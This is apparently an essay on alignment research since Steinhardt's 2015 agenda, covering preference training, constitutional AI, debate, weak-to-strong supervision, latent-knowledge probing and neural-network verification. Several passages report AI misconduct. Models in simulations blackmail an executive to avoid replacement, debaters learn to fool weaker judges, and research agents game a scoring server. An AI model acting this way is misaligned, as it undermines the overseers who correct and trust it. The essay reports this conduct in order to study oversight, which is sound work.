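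Their result gives Steinhardt's asymmetry a mathematical form. They assume that the algorithm can already predict exactly what the person would do in every situation, and show that it still cannot determine what the person wants. It might help to assume, as Steinhardt and Evans discuss, that people's choices reflect their values better when they have thought longer, taken advice or tried out the options. Steinhardt and Evans note that nobody has turned this into a practical and safe algorithm.

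Steinhardt continued to work on value learning. Open Philanthropy later recommended $1,111,000 over three years for a group he leads at Berkeley to work on areas including value learning and robustness. But the method that developers adopted on a large scale does not infer values from everyday behavior.

### Asking people to compare

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked people which of two things they liked better. Amodei was also among the authors. A person watches two video clips, each one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a computer game, and picks the better one. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a score r:

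P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

If two clips have equal scores, the model predicts a 50% chance that a person will choose either one. A gap of 1 point gives the higher-scoring clip a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Chess ratings work on the same principle. Training adjusts the scores to minimize −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. If the model gives clip A a 95% chance and the person picks A, the loss is about 0.05. If the person picks B, the loss is about 3, and training changes the scores much more.

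Meanwhile, the agent trains by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the predicted scores as its reward. People compare new clips of its behavior, and their answers update the reward model. In these experiments, people therefore needed to judge less than 1% of what the agent did.

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
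| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Substantial learning on most; failure to pass the first level of one |
| Backflips by a hopping robot | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Running on one leg | 800 | Learned in under an hour of human time |
| Driving level with other cars | about 1,300 | Level for much of the time |

Contractors took an average of three to five seconds per comparison. For an Atari game, the human labor cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and the computing about $25. The backflip best shows why the method is useful, because people can recognize a backflip without knowing how to write a reward for one.

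Armstrong and Mindermann's problem still applies to this method, because it assumes that people pick the better clip more reliably when the difference between the clips is bigger. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so a difference of 3 means they are predicted to pick the better clip 91% of the time instead of 95%. These assumptions are sensible for robots doing backflips, but they don't cover errors that many people share.

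The formula also treats a clip's score as the sum of rewards earned within it, while a person may judge the clip by what seems likely to happen next. In the driving game Enduro, people favored any progress toward passing other cars, and the agent did better than one trained on the game's own score. But rewarding promising situations can also cause problems, since the agent might stay in them without ever finishing the task.

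People also have to keep providing comparisons throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start, the Pong player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it kept up endless volleys. A learned reward is reliable only for behavior similar to what people have judged, and an agent that optimizes it soon starts to behave differently.

OpenAI and others then applied the method to language models, using pairs of written answers instead of clips. This training helped turn text predictors into assistants such as ChatGPT. It partly answers Steinhardt, because developers paid people for the missing feedback on values. But that feedback consisted of opinions of particular outputs, which is much less than an account of what people value.

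### Principles in plain English

Human comparisons are slow to collect in large numbers, and nobody can read a reward model to find out what it rewards. Developers have therefore gone back to writing values down, this time in ordinary language. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model drafts an answer, criticizes the draft using a written principle and revises it, and the developers train the model on the revisions. A model then compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and its judgments replace many of the human comparisons in the formula above.

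By 2025 and 2026 these documents had become long and detailed. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out whose instructions prevail when OpenAI, a business customer and a user want different things. OpenAI has also trained its reasoning models to recall safety rules and work through them before answering. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic explains its reasons and mostly asks Claude to use judgment, with absolute prohibitions for a few cases such as help with weapons capable of mass casualties. Anthropic also asks Claude to give human oversight priority over its own ethical views for now, because imperfect training may have left it with flawed values, a concern close to Steinhardt's.

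Written principles have an advantage over a reward model because outsiders can read and debate them. But the principles only describe the intended values, and the model still has to interpret them. When a model also does the grading, a misreading can directly affect the training signal.

None of this was possible in 2015, when no program could interpret an instruction to be honest but tactful. Language models can now interpret such an instruction because they are trained on a vast amount of text in which people praise, blame, apologize and give advice.

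### Does GPT-4 refute the old worries?

Language models' knowledge of human values undermines part of Steinhardt's argument. What people value is a fact about the world, and a model that predicts thanks for a character who breaks a promise will often get the next sentence wrong. Training on text therefore corrects mistakes about human values much as it corrects mistakes about geography. But the model also learns from the same text how swindlers and fanatics think. Training rewards it for predicting all of these people accurately, and this does not settle whose values should guide its own actions.

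A dispute over this point began in 2023. MIRI's researchers had long stressed how complicated human wishes are. Yudkowsky had written about a wish to get one's mother out of a building, which a literal-minded genie could grant by throwing her out. Soares had used Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which is told to fill a cauldron and floods the room. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that MIRI should become more hopeful because OpenAI's GPT-4 generally did what people meant, not just what they literally said.

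Barnett distinguished producing an explicit function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would from making an AI care about that function. He thought GPT-4 was well on the way to achieving the first, since anyone can ask it whether an outcome is good and get a reasonable answer. He claimed that MIRI had considered both tasks hard, and that the first had turned out easier than MIRI expected. He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that MIRI had expected advanced AI to misunderstand people.

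Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had never doubted that a superintelligence could predict human judgments. In his view, complexity matters because it makes it harder to get the right goal into an AI's preferences, which is different from getting it into the AI's predictions. Another commenter noted that a short program can also dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers what is good, which solves nothing. Barnett's defenders replied that a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, whereas developers could build a language model into the system whose decisions it judges.

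The historical record gives each side some support. Years before GPT-4, a MIRI agenda that Barnett himself quotes said that it would not be enough for a system to understand the intended goals, and that designers must also make it pursue them. But the agenda also treated learning human intentions as a serious problem in its own right. Rob Bensinger of MIRI also acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected systems to have such command of language so early, and that this changed some of their views.

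Barnett's point matters in practice because models came to understand human values while they were still weak enough for people to correct. Developers can therefore use that understanding in training, as they do with written principles. One commenter in the thread agreed that the central role of language models in AI was "a small update in favor of alignment success", but considered the opacity of deep learning a huge update against it.

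### Knowing better

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports the distinction between knowing values and acting on them. In June 2025, Anthropic reported on simulations in which AI agents at fictional companies learned that they were about to be replaced and found an executive's secret. Models from several developers resorted to blackmail, some after noting in their reasoning that it was unethical. The scenarios were contrived, but they show that a model can state a moral objection and not act on it. Claude Mythos 5's conduct in the edited hacking exercise fits this pattern.

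Anthropic's experiment with 80 flawed training environments is stronger evidence for Steinhardt's asymmetry. Those environments could hardly have taught the model that bioweapons are harmless, yet it became willing to give advice on them. More likely, its knowledge stayed about the same while its conduct got worse, and nothing in the training showed that the change was a mistake.

The same experiment also counts against a more thorough pessimism, since training aimed at alignment greatly reduced the effect. Vojta Kovarik, another participant in the Barnett thread, best states the question that remains open. He grants that current models care about people's preferences, but asks whether they still will when developers make them far more powerful and put them under much more pressure to get results. Good behavior in today's tests is only weak evidence on that question.

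A less ambitious goal than Steinhardt's may be enough. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that safety will depend less on whether AIs want the same long-term future as people than on whether they reject opportunities to go rogue. An AI could reject them for reasons quite unlike human ones. A firm refusal to deceive its overseers or escape their control is much easier to describe than everything people value, and developers can test for it directly. But the refusal has to hold on every dangerous occasion the AI meets, including ones developers cannot safely stage in advance.

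## Learning from people whose judgments are wrong

Developers who train a model on human preferences allow for occasional careless answers, but not for mistakes that everyone makes. The second research direction in *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* addressed these shared mistakes. Steinhardt argued that people are often wrong about what they value, so even a complete set of labels would contain systematic errors. Their behavior is no better a guide, since they often act against their values, which also change over time. He therefore wanted methods that provably recover people's values even though nobody can observe them directly.

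Voting, like averaging, removes only errors that people make independently. If 1,000 people answer yes-or-no questions and each is independently wrong 30% of the time, the majority is practically never wrong. If they all share a misconception that affects 30% of the questions, the majority is wrong on all of those, however many people vote.

### Raters who cheat

In *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) asked what a manager can learn from a crowd of raters when most of them may be unreliable. One of their examples is an online course in which students grade each other's work. Suppose a fraction α of the students grade essays honestly. The others may grade at random or collude to inflate their own marks, knowing exactly how the honest students behave. The teacher wants to find the best fraction β of the essays but has time to grade only a few.

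Honest students roughly agree about which essays are best, so their grades form a large cluster. If α is 20%, there is room for at most five separate clusters of that size, and the teacher can compare each with her own grades for a few random essays. Finding the clusters is hard because each student grades so few essays that two students have seldom graded the same one. The algorithm fills in the missing grades by looking for a table in which many rows are nearly alike. It also gives every student the same number of top marks, so that a cheat who praises half the essays doesn't have more influence than an honest student who praises a tenth.

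With 99% probability, the chosen essays are on average at most ε worse than the true best, on a scale from 0 to 1. Up to constants, and a logarithm in the teacher's case, this requires

1/(βα³ε⁴) grades from each student and 1/(βε²) from the teacher.

Neither each student's work nor the teacher's grows with the size of the class. But halving ε multiplies each student's work by 16 and the teacher's by about 4, and halving the fraction of honest students multiplies each student's work by 8. Steinhardt and his colleagues suspected that a better analysis could reduce the students' work, while the teacher's was already close to the minimum.

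The guarantee holds if honest raters err independently and tend to prefer what the manager prefers, even if they agree with her on only 60% of simple good-or-bad judgments. Her own ratings are essential when honest raters are in the minority, because the cheats could then copy the honest pattern of grades exactly but assign the grades to different essays. Without her ratings, the other raters' grades wouldn't show which pattern was real.

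Her ratings are also the standard of success. If she and the honest students all mistake long essays for good ones, the algorithm will reliably find long essays. The theorem protects against dishonest raters, but not against honest people who are wrong about what they value.

In *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016), Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant extended the approach to many other kinds of data. They assume that a fraction α of the data is genuine and nothing about the rest. Suppose a third of the answers to a survey are genuine, and the answers form three equal groups with averages of 2, 5 and 9. The answers alone aren't enough to identify the right average, but a list of all three contains it. False data can shift the result only slightly if they resemble the genuine data, while very different false data form a separate group.

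When the quantity being estimated is an average, the best answer on the list has an error of roughly σ/√α, where σ measures the spread of the genuine data and α is the fraction of the data that is genuine. Again ignoring constants and logarithms, the error is about 2σ if a quarter of the data is genuine and about 10σ if one hundredth is. A few verified data points are enough to choose from the list, and the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. Someone can check a few survey answers by hand, but nobody has verified data on the values people would hold on reflection.

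### Feedback as a cost

Amodei and colleagues avoided this difficulty in 2016 by treating good feedback as hard to get. They proposed semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which a robot seldom sees its reward. That reward might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. The robot's performance counts in every attempt, or episode, including those that nobody inspects. In the active version, the robot can request to see the reward when it would learn the most from it.

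Between full inspections, a cleaning robot can use a chain of signals that are easier to collect. Visible dirt might predict the user's answer to "is the room clean?", and that answer might predict the result of a full inspection. Occasional inspections let the designer check and correct these signals. Suppose a dirt sensor rates 90% of 10,000 rooms as clean, but in a random sample of 100 inspected rooms its figure is 15 percentage points too high. The designer can correct the overall estimate to about 75%. The robot also has reason to clean properly, because an inspector would find dirt swept under the rug that the sensor misses.

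Preference training put much of this into practice, but it depends on the person inspecting the work to judge it correctly. Researchers have since turned to systems that may outperform their supervisors at the task itself. Supervisors might not be able to judge such a system's work correctly even with unlimited time to inspect it.

### Two advocates and a judge

Irving and colleagues proposed debate for this purpose in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers, and a less capable judge picks the winner. Irving and colleagues hoped that a false claim would be easier to expose than to defend. Suppose one system presents the result of a million-step calculation and the other disputes it. They compare their values at the halfway point. If the values match, the disagreement begins in the second half, and otherwise in the first. After 20 halvings, only one step is left, and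 the judge can check it by hand.

Most arguments don't divide so neatly, and a dishonest debater may offer one so tangled that its opponent can't find the flaw. Theorists have designed versions of debate to counter this. A separate weakness is that if the judge always gets a certain kind of step wrong, a dishonest debater can steer the dispute toward one. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, cite a theoretical analysis which found that such systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that a varied jury might reduce the risk.

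In early experiments, debate helped mainly when the debaters could read a passage that the judge could not. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that this benefit shrank when the judge could read the passage too, so some of it came from debaters finding the relevant evidence rather than from better checking of arguments.

Carro's team came closer to Steinhardt's concern by testing people who started with false beliefs. Non-experts chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technological development, such as mirror life. They chose once before and once after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. About half of them began with a mistaken view of the general topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single AI argued for one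 answer, and accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Weighted voting among several judges did best, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

The improvement is encouraging, but the final score of 57.6% is low. Random guessing would score 50%, and the two are hard to tell apart with an average of about 100 people per experiment. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the change there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

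AI judges improved less consistently. In one setting, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop may be due to chance. When several copies of one model deliberated, a minority with the right answer switched to the majority's answer more often than a minority with the wrong one. In panels of different models, minorities with the wrong answer switched more often, which supports using varied juries.

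Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps an AI judge. In their version of debate, a strong model proposes a solution and a critic agrees or disagrees with it. The table compares the judge's performance under debate with its performance under consultancy. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions.

| Task | Debater (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Gain from debate, in points |
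|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Logic puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

The three large gains came mostly from judges no longer accepting wrong solutions. This is useful for training, because rewarding a model for wrong solutions reinforces bad reasoning. In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the critic had no clear advantage and the judge often just summarized what it had read. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. A single critique also worked about as well as a longer exchange, so the judges seem to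 have benefited from a second opinion more than from debate itself.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used debate to train a model by reinforcement learning, with a weaker model as the judge. Debate led to less reward hacking than the standard method, in which an AI judge assigns rewards without a debate. However, the debaters tended to learn to fool the judge unless the experimenters restricted them. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left little room to explain a subtle error. Accuracy also leveled off below what training on verified answers could achieve.

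A wider gap in ability between overseer and overseen system makes oversight harder. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison of four oversight games. Success rates in all four fell as the overseen system became stronger, and debate had the highest success rate for a given gap.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

Weak-to-strong training accepts that the supervisor is poor and asks whether the student can surpass it. A small model labels examples, a larger one trains on those labels, and experimenters measure

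share of the gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is what the larger model scores after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 12 of 20 points, or 60%.

A student model can outperform its teacher because it has already learned much of the subject in pretraining. Random errors are hard to learn, so the student may learn the task instead. But a teacher's systematic errors follow a pattern, so a capable student can learn them too.

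In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a set of chat preferences. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then looked for better methods and recovered 97% after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. The best method also recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in code, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

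Another method that the Claude agents found recovered 78% on the chat data and resembles what Steinhardt had asked for. It estimates how reliable the teacher is on different kinds of examples and combines the teacher's labels with the strong model's own view. Suppose the strong model gives an answer a 70% chance of being correct, and the teacher, who is right 60% of the time on such examples, rejects it. By Bayes' rule the answer still has a chance of

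(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 61%,

and the student trains on that figure instead of the rejection.

This was the only method that Wen and colleagues tried with a production model, Claude Sonnet 4. The gain was half a point, within the noise. Anthropic calls the method the agents' most effective, although 78% was well below the best result. The researchers suspect that they failed to draw out the strong model's knowledge, since they had prompted it only for a one-word choice between two answers.

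The agents also had help that real supervisors would lack, because they could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that scored them against the correct answers. Some found ways around the task, including one that noticed the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right and ignored the teacher. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries. For a task that no human can judge, there would be no correct answers to put on the server, so researchers could not measure a result like the 97% recovery.

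### Looking for truth inside a model

Steinhardt has also tried to do without human judgments. With Burns, Ye and Klein, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), he looked for signs of truth in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into two statements, one answering yes and the other no. A probe, which is a simple function of the activations, assigns them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true. Training adjusts the probe to minimize the average of

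(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The left-hand term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for opposite answers. The right-hand term discourages the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.05, two of 0.5 give 0.25, and two of 0.9 give 1.45. The calculation uses no labels, so the probe cannot learn mistakes from them. On ten varied datasets, the method did better than simply asking the model, as Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues recount in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026).

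But a yes and a no differ in more than truth. If a prompt mentions that Alice believes the answer is yes, then "Alice would agree" fits the formula just as well as "this is true". Farquhar and colleagues showed in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that the probe can pick up a character's opinion instead of the truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) traces the problem to a hidden assumption. The method first removes the most prominent difference between the statements, the words "yes" and "no", and then assumes that the next most prominent difference is knowledge.

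A later method, from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. On small training sets, it worked as well as training with correct labels. To find its limits, the paper tested it on the judgments of an imagined person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. The model was asked only which of two poems was better, and the method did no better than guessing. The test was designed to be impossible, but it illustrates a difficulty in using such methods to learn values. They find ideas that are already prominent in the model, and what people usually say they value may well be more prominent than what they would value on reflection.

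Canavan and colleagues tested several of these methods under harder conditions. In some tests, a feature such as political leaning was more prominent than truth. In others, nearly all the training examples were of one kind, or some questions had no definite answer. They also trained probes on easy questions, such as which of two numbers is larger, hoping the probes would work on hard ones. No method was reliable across the tests, and combining several helped only partly.

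### Guarantees and their assumptions

Some oversight methods come with proofs. In one theoretical version of debate, an honest debater needs only modest computing power, even against a dishonest one with exponentially more, because the extra power gives no advantage. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) offers formal guarantees for supervising an agent while it works. It combines the kind of caution researchers developed to avoid side effects with conformal methods, which typically use past cases with known outcomes to set a threshold. Such a threshold can limit how often errors occur if new cases resemble the old ones, but it can't detect mistakes in how people judged the old ones.

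No developer is known to rely on these proofs. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading laboratory using such oversight protocols in production. Laboratories do use preference training, but it has no guarantee against errors that most raters share.

Steinhardt asked for guarantees "under well-understood assumptions". The crowd-rating theorem has clear assumptions, but one is that a manager's judgment sets the standard, and nobody has found a substitute for her on questions of values. Debate has the same problem. In 2025 Buhl and colleagues sketched how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe. The argument depends on debate producing a reward signal that developers can trust, but people judging debates on unfamiliar science were right only 57.6% of the time.

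## Formal specification and proof

The guarantees for crowd rating and debate depend on a person's judgment as the standard. Formal verification instead uses a formula as the standard, and a proof that the system satisfies it for every input, including untested ones. In *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*, Steinhardt wrote that nobody knew how to state meaningful properties of an AI system formally, and that even with a clear statement, verifying a large system was "extremely challenging".

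### What the formula would have to contain

A specification for a program f usually has the form

for every input x in X, the output f(x) lies in Y(x),

where X is the set of inputs that the program has to handle and Y(x) is the set of acceptable outputs for x. If the program adds up bills, Y(x) contains only the correct total.

Steinhardt's counterexample was a nearly perfect speech transcriber. X would have to include every recording of human speech, with all its accents, coughs and traffic noise, and no known formula distinguishes these recordings from other sounds. Y(x) would have to specify whether "gonna" may become "going to" and whether to keep every "um". An engineer could define the right transcript as whatever a careful listener would write, but a prover can't calculate what that would be. Word error rates avoid the problem only because they are measured on recordings that someone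 has already transcribed.

In August 2015 Steinhardt discussed verification with Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, who was looking for computer security research that might take decades and matter once AI was far more advanced. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Jacob Steinhardt, August 19, 2015* (2015), computer scientists could verify only low-level contracts (requirements). For example, they could prove that an algorithm never reads data it isn't permitted to read, or that a number stays within a certain range. They lacked the mathematics to state complicated contracts about the real world.

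Attackers could get around even the simple contracts through side channels, which are routes that the contract doesn't mention. Suppose an engineer proves that a program never outputs a password, but the program takes slightly longer to reject a guess that has more correct letters at the start. An attacker with a precise clock can work out the password letter by letter, even though the proof is still valid. Steinhardt expected more gaps of this kind as systems became more complicated and interacted more with the outside world. He thought that too little research had been done on how to state complex real-world contracts formally, and that other researchers would follow if someone developed better tools. The notes list Lean, a theorem prover from Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University, among the relevant projects.

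### Checking a tiny network

Researchers made faster progress on proof, by starting with properties that are easy to state. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, explain their method with a network that has one input, two hidden neurons and one output:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = h₁ + h₂.

Each hidden neuron passes on a positive value and replaces a negative one with zero, an operation known as a ReLU. Suppose x is how far a drone has drifted off course, from −1 km (left) to 1 km (right), and y is the strength of the steering correction, which must never exceed 1.5. Nobody can test every value of x, but it is possible to follow the whole range through the network:

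1. Since x lies between −1 and 1, so does −x.
2. Each hidden neuron therefore outputs a value between 0 and 1.
3. The output y, their sum, lies between 0 and 2.

The upper limit of 2 is above 1.5, so this calculation neither proves the property nor produces a drift that violates it. The limit is too high because it allows both neurons to reach 1 together, which would require the drone to be on both sides of its course at once. Splitting the problem into two cases gives a tighter limit. If x is between 0 and 1, then h₂ is 0 and y is at most 1. If x is between −1 and 0, then h₁ is 0 and y is again at most 1. The two cases cover every possible drift, so the property holds.

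Splitting gives exact answers but can be extremely slow, because each ReLU may double the number of cases. A network with 300 ReLUs could have 2³⁰⁰ cases, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues show that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in the worst case.

### Collision avoidance for drones

Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, avoids most of the splitting. It searches for an input that would violate the property, lets ReLUs temporarily have impossible values, and repairs them as it goes. It splits a ReLU into cases only after repairing it five times. Splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest.

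They tried it on 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs. Its inputs describe the distance, directions and speeds of the drone and an approaching aircraft, and it recommends one of five actions: no change of course ("clear of conflict"), or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The networks take up less than 3 MB and could replace a table of more than 2 GB, which might not fit on certified aircraft hardware. Certification had previously included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network can still fail in an encounter between the simulated ones.

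Reluplex proved two properties of 42 networks that rule out "clear of conflict" in specified situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. It took more than five hours to prove that a network always advises a strong right turn when an aircraft is near and approaching from the left. When the two aircraft were at very different altitudes and the previous advice had been a weak left turn, a network was supposed to repeat that advice or report no conflict. After 11 hours, Reluplex found an encounter in which the network did neither. Stanford HAI's *Progress Toward Safe and Reliable AI* (2019) reports that a different network later corrected this fault.

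The researchers had specified that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-rated option when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Of the 36 networks they checked, 35 violated this. They then decided that the behavior was acceptable, because the networks strongly favor repeating their previous advice, even if that was to turn. The specification was wrong, even though the domain had only a few inputs and five possible outputs.

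Reluplex also uses ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. Katz and colleagues kept the rounding errors small but acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct answer.

### Certificates against every small attack

Steinhardt worked on proof himself, in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Aditi Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Percy Liang, 2018). Attackers can make an image classifier fail by changing a picture so slightly that people don't notice. Researchers had proposed a series of defenses, and stronger attacks had defeated many of them. The three looked for a certificate that would hold against all attacks of a given kind, including ones nobody had invented. The attacker they considered knows everything about the network and can change each pixel's brightness by up to ε = 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1.

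Let f(x) be the score of a wrong label minus the score of the right one, so that an attack succeeds if it makes f positive. If f is a simple weighted sum of the pixels, the attacker's best move is to shift every pixel by ε in the harmful direction. This raises f by

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|),

where the w's are the weights of the d pixels. Suppose f(x) is −0.8. If the sizes of the weights add up to 6, the worst case is −0.8 + 0.1 × 6 = −0.2, and no attack can succeed. If they add up to 10, the worst case is 0.2, and an attack exists.

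In a neural network, the effect of a pixel depends on the rest of the picture, so Raghunathan and colleagues use the largest total effect anywhere within the attacker's reach. Calculating it exactly is impractical, but semidefinite programming gives an upper limit. Using this limit may deny a certificate to a safe image, but never grants one to an unsafe image.

They also added the limit to the training objective, so that the network learned to be easy to certify. The network had one hidden layer of 500 neurons and classified handwritten digits. Its error was 4.2% on unaltered images and about 15% under a strong known attack. The certificate guaranteed that no permitted attack could push the error above 35%, so the true worst case lies between about 15% and 35%.

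Without this special training, the certificates were useless even for a network that resisted attacks well. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, found the same with a simple method that tracks ranges of possible values through a network. The resulting bounds can be very loose on ordinary networks, but training can make them tight, and training this way outperformed more sophisticated methods. Verification may therefore depend on designing systems for it from the start, as engineers already do with software they intend to verify. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, later introduced a method that gave meaningful guarantees for three networks that had not been trained for its certificates.

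Guarantees still reduce accuracy. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) give figures in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* for classifiers trained with recent methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes. When an attacker may change each color value by up to 2 steps out of 255, one design has 83.5% ordinary accuracy and 66.0% certified accuracy. For changes of up to 8 steps, the same design reaches only 57.2% and 35.5%, so preparing for stronger attacks lowers accuracy even on unaltered photographs.

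The property is also a stand-in for imperceptible change, which Raghunathan and colleagues note is difficult to define formally. They say researchers instead limit how much each pixel can change. The certificate doesn't cover moving a handwritten digit slightly to one side, because that changes many pixels by more than 0.1, even though anyone could still read the digit. It also doesn't cover images from a new hospital or a new type of camera.

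### The size of networks that tools can verify

In the annual competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, each tool is given a network and a property, and has to prove the property or find a counterexample within a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight participating teams. A year later, eleven tools were submitted. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines limits on each neuron with splitting into cases, much like the drone example, but runs on graphics processors. It settled 94% of the 3,373 problems in the main track.

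| Network | Parameters | Problems | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Power-grid predictions | 4,000 to 680,000 | 69 | 98.6% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 80% |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

Progress since Reluplex has been large. The winner needed only about two seconds for each of the first ten collision-avoidance problems. But parameter counts alone are misleading, because some of the VGG-16 problems let the attacker change only one pixel out of about 150,000. On traffic signs, the winner settled 36 problems by finding a successful attack and proved no network safe.

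The vision transformers are the most similar to today's language models, which use the same basic design. They have only two or three layers, because their makers deliberately kept them small to make them easier to verify. The largest language models have millions of times as many parameters. The makers also left out the easiest problems, which makes 61.5% look worse than it is.

The tools also make mistakes. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. When a tool reports a proof, the organizers can detect an error only if another tool finds a counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, far more than the winner did. Nobody refuted any of them, but that doesn't show the proofs are correct. In the long run, the organizers want every tool to produce proofs that others can check.

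### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes to extend formal guarantees from small networks to AI systems in general. It calls for a world model that describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces an auditable proof that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee is meant to be quantitative, such as a limit on the probability of an accident. The paper argues that this approach is necessary and that the main alternatives are inadequate.

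The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder of high-risk research, put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a program based on the idea. David Dalrymple, who co-wrote the proposal, led it. The plan was for AI to help write the world models and proofs, and for a verified gatekeeper to check each plan or program that another AI produces, so that nobody would have to verify that AI's billions of weights.

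Critics mainly attack the world model. A proof about physical events requires accurate laws and accurate data about the starting conditions, and people have neither for most of what an AI might do in the world. Suppose a proof limits the chance of a serious accident to one in a million if the world model is right. If there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important, the overall limit is about 1%, or 10,000 times higher, and nearly all of it comes from uncertainty about the model.

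Supporters can reply that engineers have good models of some important systems, such as power grids. In the competition's power-grid problems, a network predicts how to run a grid, and the property to be checked is that its predictions violate physical and operating limits, such as the balance of power at each junction, by no more than a set tolerance. The winning tool settled 68 of the 69 problems. This is a good argument for using the approach in grids, aircraft and factories, but it gives little support for using it on an agent that writes emails or browses the web, where no equations describe how people will respond. Much of Steinhardt's concern was about systems with such an open-ended range of tasks.

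The other main dispute was about timing. Critics doubted that AI would make verification much easier before dangerous systems arrived. Supporters blamed slow progress partly on neglect, since few programmers learned formal methods even though Alan Turing had published a proof of a program's correctness in 1949. By late 2026, events had largely settled the dispute over proof in the supporters' favor, but the world models were still missing.

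### When proofs become cheap

A theorem prover such as Lean checks every step of a proof with a small core program. The check does not depend on the author being careful, honest or human, so people can accept a proof from an AI they would not otherwise trust. In 2026 AI agents turned very large bodies of mathematics into proofs of this kind within weeks.

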